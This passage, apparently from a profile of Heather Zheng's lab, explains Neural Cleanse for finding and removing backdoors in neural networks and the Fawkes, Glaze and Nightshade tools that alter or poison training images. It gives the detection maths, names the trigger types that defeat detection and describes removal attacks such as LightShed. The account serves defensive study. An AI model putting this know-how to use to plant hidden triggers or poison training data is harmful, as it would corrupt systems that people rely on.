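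In tests, a motor twisted the bracelet slightly while a loudspeaker played recorded speech. Phones recorded the speech from a metre away at angles from 0 to 180 degrees, and IBM's speech recogniser transcribed it. The software got 96.6% of the words wrong with the bracelet on, compared with 57.6% for a $799 commercial jammer and 38.9% for a flat design from earlier research. It got about 30% wrong with no jammer, so the flat design achieved little on average. Neither the commercial jammer nor the flat design had any real effect on phones behind it.

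The bracelet jammed hidden microphones through cloth, paper and foam, keeping the error rate above 97%. When the microphone was inside a plastic box, the error rate was only 41%, compared with 38% without jamming. A cardboard box shielded the microphone almost as well. This is a serious weakness in a device meant to defeat hidden microphones. The bracelet can also unintentionally jam hearing aids and emergency devices.

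Twelve people aged 18 to 26 took turns wearing the bracelet during group conversations and then read the recogniser's transcripts. They rated the bracelet's privacy protection at 5.4 out of 7. The rating shows that they liked the idea and were impressed by the garbled transcripts, but it doesn't measure how much privacy they gained, because they had no session without the jammer for comparison.

### Neural Cleanse

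Bolun Wang, who had decoded Waze's messages, was also the first author of the lab's best-known paper on backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a face recogniser might work normally except on people wearing a certain sticker, whom it identifies as Bill Gates. Someone who trains the network can plant this backdoor by adding the sticker to a fraction of the training photographs and labelling those photographs "Bill Gates". Tests on photographs without the sticker won't reveal it.

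*Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, describes a way to find and remove backdoors in neural networks. Getting a network to label every photograph "Bill Gates" normally requires large changes to the photographs, but if the network has a backdoor for that label, a small sticker is enough to trigger it. The defender can therefore search for a label that requires unusually small changes, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

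#### Finding the trigger

For each label y, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign y to every image. The change has two parts. A pattern d gives new colours, and a mask m gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1. Where m is 0 the original pixel x stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The computer looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·d)) + λ|m|

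over a set of clean images, where f is the network. The first term is small when the network answers y. The second is the total of the mask values, so it penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ as the search ran so that more than 99% of the images ended up with label y. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the mask and the pattern.

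This gives one mask size per label. The method then needs to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. It takes the median size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that middle value. A few extreme labels hardly affect either. A label's anomaly index is

|size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the median absolute deviation is 10, and one label has a mask of size 20. Its index is 80 ÷ 14.8, or about 5.4. The method flags labels with small masks and an index above 2, so it would flag this one.

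#### Repairing the network

Once the defender has a trigger, the most reliable repair is to retrain the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. For PubFig, a small dataset, they used all the training images. They infected four networks themselves and obtained two more from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons.

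| Network | Labels | Attack success before and after repair | Accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10 | 99.9% → 0.6% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 43 | 97.4% → 0.1% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% → 6.7% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| PubFig, faces | 65 | 97.0% → 6.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Trojan Square, faces | 2,622 | 99.9% → 3.7% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
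| Trojan Watermark, faces | 2,622 | 97.6% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

All six infected networks had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The method also found the right label each time, though it wrongly flagged 23 others in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. A threshold of 2 is rather loose for a network with 1,283 labels, since about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution, or 29 labels, would fall that far below the middle. The false alarms did little harm, because repairing those labels as well lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

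The recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. In the four networks that the group infected, it was in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan networks, it was much smaller and somewhere else in the image. The difference limited a second kind of repair, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. After the group switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square, the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, but retraining repaired the network.

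#### Where the method fails

One successful journey was enough to prove that Waze had a flaw, at least until Waze changed the app. Six detected backdoors can't prove in the same way that Neural Cleanse will detect a seventh, because the next attacker is free to use a trigger that the group didn't try. Wang and colleagues knew this and attacked their own defence in five ways. Random colours in the trigger didn't defeat it, but the other four variants exposed weaknesses:

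- Large triggers. On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. A trigger that size is easier for a person to notice, unless the attacker finds a way to disguise it.
- Many infected labels. With backdoors to more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs, small masks were no longer unusual enough to stand out. The search still recovered the triggers, so a cautious defender could repair every label without waiting for an alarm.
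- Several triggers for one label. Each run found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair dealt with all nine in the test.
- Triggers that work only on some inputs. If a sticker turns only one person into Bill Gates, the defender has to search every pair of labels, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. The group tried this on a single pair of handwritten digits.

A full search was slow for large networks. It took 5.2 hours for YouTube Face on one graphics processor, though dropping unlikely labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. Poor settings can also make both detection and repair much worse.

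Later research moved to attacks that fit Neural Cleanse's assumptions less well. The method searches for one fixed pattern that works on every image, so a trigger that keeps changing is a problem for its basic idea as well as its threshold. By 2021 there were detectors for triggers that are translucent, change from one image to the next, or move and change shape. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) detected backdoors without searching for a trigger, by feeding a network specially designed test images and examining its responses.

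Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers and said the main open question was how to extend the method to other kinds of data. Language models are hard to check this way because a model that writes free text has no short list of labels to test one by one, so the defender must first guess what the hidden behaviour might be. Searching through words is also harder than searching through pixels, because a computer can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but it can't make such a small change to a word.

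## Protecting images from AI training: Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

Neural Cleanse helps network owners when someone has tampered with their training data. From 2020, Zheng's lab also developed three tools for tampering with training data. Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade alter pictures so that a model trained on them without permission performs worse.

### Small changes with large effects

A network that handles images turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, which serves as its internal description of the picture. In a face recogniser, two photographs of the same person have similar features. The tools look for a change that people barely notice but that moves a picture's features a long way, towards those of a chosen target. If x is the picture, t is the target and Φ gives the features, the computer looks for the change δ that minimises

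distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), with |δ| no larger than p

Here |δ| estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person, and p is the limit on that difference. The computer finds δ with gradients, as in Neural Cleanse.

A simplified example shows why a faint change can be enough. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose a feature is calculated by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Raising or lowering every number by 1 at random shifts the feature by about 9, because most of the changes cancel out, while choosing each direction to raise the feature shifts it by 7,864. Real features are more complicated, but they also respond far more strongly to a coordinated change than to random noise of the same size.

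| Tool | Picture | Target | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Photo of the user | Photo of someone else | A face recogniser fails to name the user |
| Glaze | Artwork | The same work in another style | A generator fails to copy the artist's style |
| Nightshade | Picture of one thing, such as a dog | Picture of another, such as a cat | A generator draws cats when asked for dogs |

Users rarely have access to the model that will later train on their pictures. The tools therefore calculate the change on a publicly available network and rely on other networks having similar weaknesses. Much of the criticism is about whether a change will work on networks that don't exist yet.

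### Fawkes

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) was a response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photos from the internet for facial recognition. It alters a user's photos so that a model trained on them associates the user's name with the wrong features. When the model later receives an ordinary photo of the user, perhaps from a street camera, the features are closer to someone else's, so it returns that person's name. The model need not include the person whose features the altered photos imitate, but it must include other people to confuse the user with. Protection was 68% when the model covered only two people and over 99% when it covered more than six.

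That percentage is the share of the user's unaltered photos that the model gets wrong. The group tested Fawkes with four networks and reached 100% when the user and the tracker had the same one. When they had different networks, protection was at least 95%, provided that Fawkes calculated the changes on a network trained to resist small perturbations. The group called the results "robust" cloaks. They then tried three commercial services with photos of one of the co-authors, uploading 50 and testing with another 32:

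| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This result is impressive, but it comes from a test on one person. Even for that person, 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

Fawkes also works badly if the tracker finds unaltered photos, which friends and employers may well have posted. Once more than 15% of the user's photos were unaltered, protection fell below 39%. To remedy this, the group recommended a second account, with pictures altered to have features like the user's real ones. Such accounts are called Sybil accounts, and the lab had worked for years on detecting them. The second account kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the photos were unaltered.

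In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues objected that users have to commit to a change before posting a photo, while a tracker can keep the photo and wait for a better network. In their tests, the original Fawkes worked only against the network it was designed to fool. An update from April 2021 worked against several others but failed against two based on more recent research. Updating also failed to protect early users. When half of a person's photos had the original protection and half had the updated one, a network that the update could otherwise fool made mistakes on only 6% of new photos.

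People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by then. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried that some users would post photos they would otherwise have kept private, and argued for legislation instead.

Shan and colleagues had already written in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, but this admission doesn't answer the objection. Faces change slowly, so a photo that fools trackers for a year and then identifies its owner for the next decade offers little protection. The 2020 and 2021 versions are not a reliable defence against current face recognisers.

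### Glaze

Fawkes led to Glaze after some artists emailed to ask, "Can you do this for art?", as Zheng recalled in a 2024 University of Chicago podcast. She and Zhao joined an online town hall where artists described image generators trained on their work without consent. Zheng found their accounts shocking.

Anyone can train a public image generator further on about 20 works by one artist in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The generator will then draw any subject in that artist's style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) first tried Fawkes against this kind of imitation, and it did poorly. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but a generator's features describe everything in the picture, including objects, positions and colours. Most of the change Fawkes is allowed to make to an image therefore goes to features unrelated to style.

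Nobody knows how to define "style" mathematically, but Glaze avoids the need to through its choice of target. It uses existing software to repaint the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, while keeping the content the same. The original and the target differ mainly in style, so moving the original towards the target mainly changes its style features.

The group tested Glaze on two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, with works by four current artists and 195 historical ones. Their main measure was the judgement of other artists, who saw four imitations beside four real works and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. The figures are the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful":

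| Generator | Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Current | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Current | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

DALL·E-mega imitated artists' styles poorly even without Glaze, so the Stable Diffusion rows are a better measure of how well Glaze works. When Glaze protected only a quarter of an artist's training pictures, the rating was still 87.2%.

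The larger of the group's two surveys had 1,156 artists. More than 92% said they would post work altered by the standard amount, and almost a third would accept plainly visible changes. "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection," one wrote. The artists came through professional networks that were already campaigning against AI imitation, and they were asked to rate the success of a protection tool. Both facts probably raised the ratings.

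The group also tested Glaze against the kind of training that had defeated Fawkes, and Glaze's rating stayed above 88%. They argued that weakening a cloak helps face recognition more than it helps style mimicry. A face recogniser outputs a single name, which may be correct if the cloak is weak. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a weak cloak shifts the style a little, and a slightly wrong style may be useless to someone copying an artist.

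#### Attempts to remove Glaze

Other researchers soon published IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze. Zheng and her colleagues ran the method's own code and replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They argued that IMPRESS did little to remove Glaze's protection from the work of artists who weren't already famous, and that its inventors had relied on automatic scores when they should have asked people.

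Hönig, Rando and colleagues addressed both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They used art by five historical and five contemporary artists, and asked people to compare imitations from models trained on protected art with imitations from models trained on unprotected art. People would prefer the imitations based on protected art 50% of the time if protection did nothing, and about 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

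Glaze's original results implied that an imitation from protected art would beat one from unprotected art at most 10% of the time. It could win only if imitating the protected art had succeeded, which happened 6% of the time, or if imitating the unprotected art had failed, which happened 4% of the time. Hönig and colleagues found 30% without trying to remove the protection, apparently because they had trained the generator with slightly different settings. When they processed the images in simple ways with existing tools, the median rose to 40%. The protection worked no better for contemporary artists than for historical ones.

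The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the group approached didn't want to join a study that might discredit protective tools. Artists would probably notice more flaws. But an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies ordinary buyers, and this study compared protected with unprotected art directly, so it is the better guide to how Glaze performs against a determined forger. Protection varied a lot among the ten artists, though, and ten are too few to show who is most at risk.

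The lab responded with Glaze 2.1, which was designed to resist these methods. Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that the update targets the methods, but point out that art posted with earlier versions remains exposed and that someone may defeat 2.1 too. They expect the same problems with protections for other media, including a 2024 method for video that Zheng co-authored.

Artists have kept downloading Glaze despite this. They had downloaded it 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release, and Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* later gave a figure of 1.3 million. Zhao said "millions" in Cognitive World's *Protecting Artists from AI*, a March 2026 interview. The lab also runs WebGlaze, a free online version for people without a powerful computer.

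### Nightshade

Glaze interferes with someone who trains a model on one artist's work, and it works only if a good share of that work is protected. It does little against a company that trains a general-purpose generator on hundreds of millions of pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets those generators with data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model learns something false.

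To poison a collection this large, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images, only 0.1% of the captions contain "dog" and 0.04% contain "fantasy". Nightshade alters photos of dogs so that the features a model extracts from them resemble those of cats. It leaves the captions unchanged, and to a person each picture still matches its caption. The altered pictures all change the model in the same way, whereas ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

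The group trained one generator from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 images each. They attacked 121 concepts and used an image classifier and a study with 185 people to measure how often the generated images failed to match the prompt. The attack worked 70 to 80% of the time with 50 altered images per concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200.

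The damage also spread to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" spoiled images of "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt didn't avoid the problem. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan but not of Van Gogh. When the group poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL generated worse images of everything. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise.

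Zhao said in the podcast that 100 or 200 images could be enough even though models train on hundreds of millions. However, the model trained from scratch needed altered images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If the same proportion held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, which has roughly 600,000 captions about dogs, the attack would take at least 12,000 images. The existing models were harder targets because they had already learned each concept from far more clean images. About 100 altered images per concept were still enough, but each update contained only 100,000 clean images. Poisoning 250 concepts took 25,000 altered images, or one for every four clean ones. One artist couldn't produce that many, though a large group could. The experiments don't show that Nightshade has damaged any company's generator.

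#### LightShed and later tests

Shan and colleagues tested several filters that a company might use. The one based on training loss and the one based on matching images to captions each caught only 47% of the altered images. Two years later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and removed the protection. It also worked against Glaze. Because the tools are public, anyone can study how they change an image.

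According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this success is likely due to the changes being more regular than the images that contain them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can now defeat such protections.

The Nightshade paper had already argued that detection still gives artists what they want, because a company that finds and discards the altered images isn't training on them. That argument doesn't hold for LightShed, which lets a company clean the images and train on them without the damage. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade "are still at risk". Her group says it aims to help develop better protection for artists.

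Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. In December 2025, the lab's account for Glaze and Nightshade still linked to both tools and announced a new nonprofit, ETCH (The Glaze Project, 2025).

### Zheng's case for the tools

Zhao gives many of the lab's interviews, and readers can easily mistake his views for Zheng's. In the 2024 podcast, Zhao called the talk of machine intelligence "overblown" and thought language models were reaching their limits, a prediction that has since proved wrong. He also testified before the Illinois legislature in 2023 and proposed certifying human-made art in a talk of his own.

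In the podcast, Zheng argued for Nightshade mainly on economic grounds. She called it a "collective copyright protection", which works only if many people use it. If enough pictures online are poisoned, paying artists becomes cheaper than finding and removing the poisoned pictures. She said the purpose is not to stop anyone from training generators: "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine." She expected writing, voices and choreography to face the same problem as art, and hoped the tools would give people time to work on "law and policy changes".

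She took this case to a wider audience in a talk at the Harris Theater in Chicago on 26 September 2025 (TEDxChicago, *Join Heather Zheng*). According to the organiser's summary, invisible changes to what people post can protect them from exploitation, shift power towards them and create "incentives for ethical AI development". TEDxChicago's *How artists can protect their work from AI* connects this to identity, which it describes as the sum of a person's knowledge, experiences and actions. On that view, a painter's style deserves protection for much the same reason as a face does.

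A company has a reason to pay artists only while licences cost less than removing the poison or living with the damage. LightShed, presented a month before the talk, made removal look much easier. Cleaning billions of pictures still costs money, and a careless company may not bother, but the incentive to buy licences is weaker than it looked in 2024. Zheng's case therefore depends more on the changes in the law that she hopes for.

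### Prizes for the artist tools

Glaze won most of its prizes in 2023, before Hönig and colleagues published their tests. The Glaze Project lists the Internet Defense Prize and a Distinguished Paper Award from USENIX, an association for computing systems research, the Chicago Innovation Award, and a special mention in TIME's Best Inventions. In 2024 the Concept Art Association gave the work its Community Impact Award. The association had helped distribute the Glaze survey, so it was not a neutral judge, but it was well placed to know what the tools meant to artists.

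These prizes honour joint work. According to the University of Chicago, TIME's separate TIME100 AI list named Zhao alone, partly for Glaze and Nightshade.
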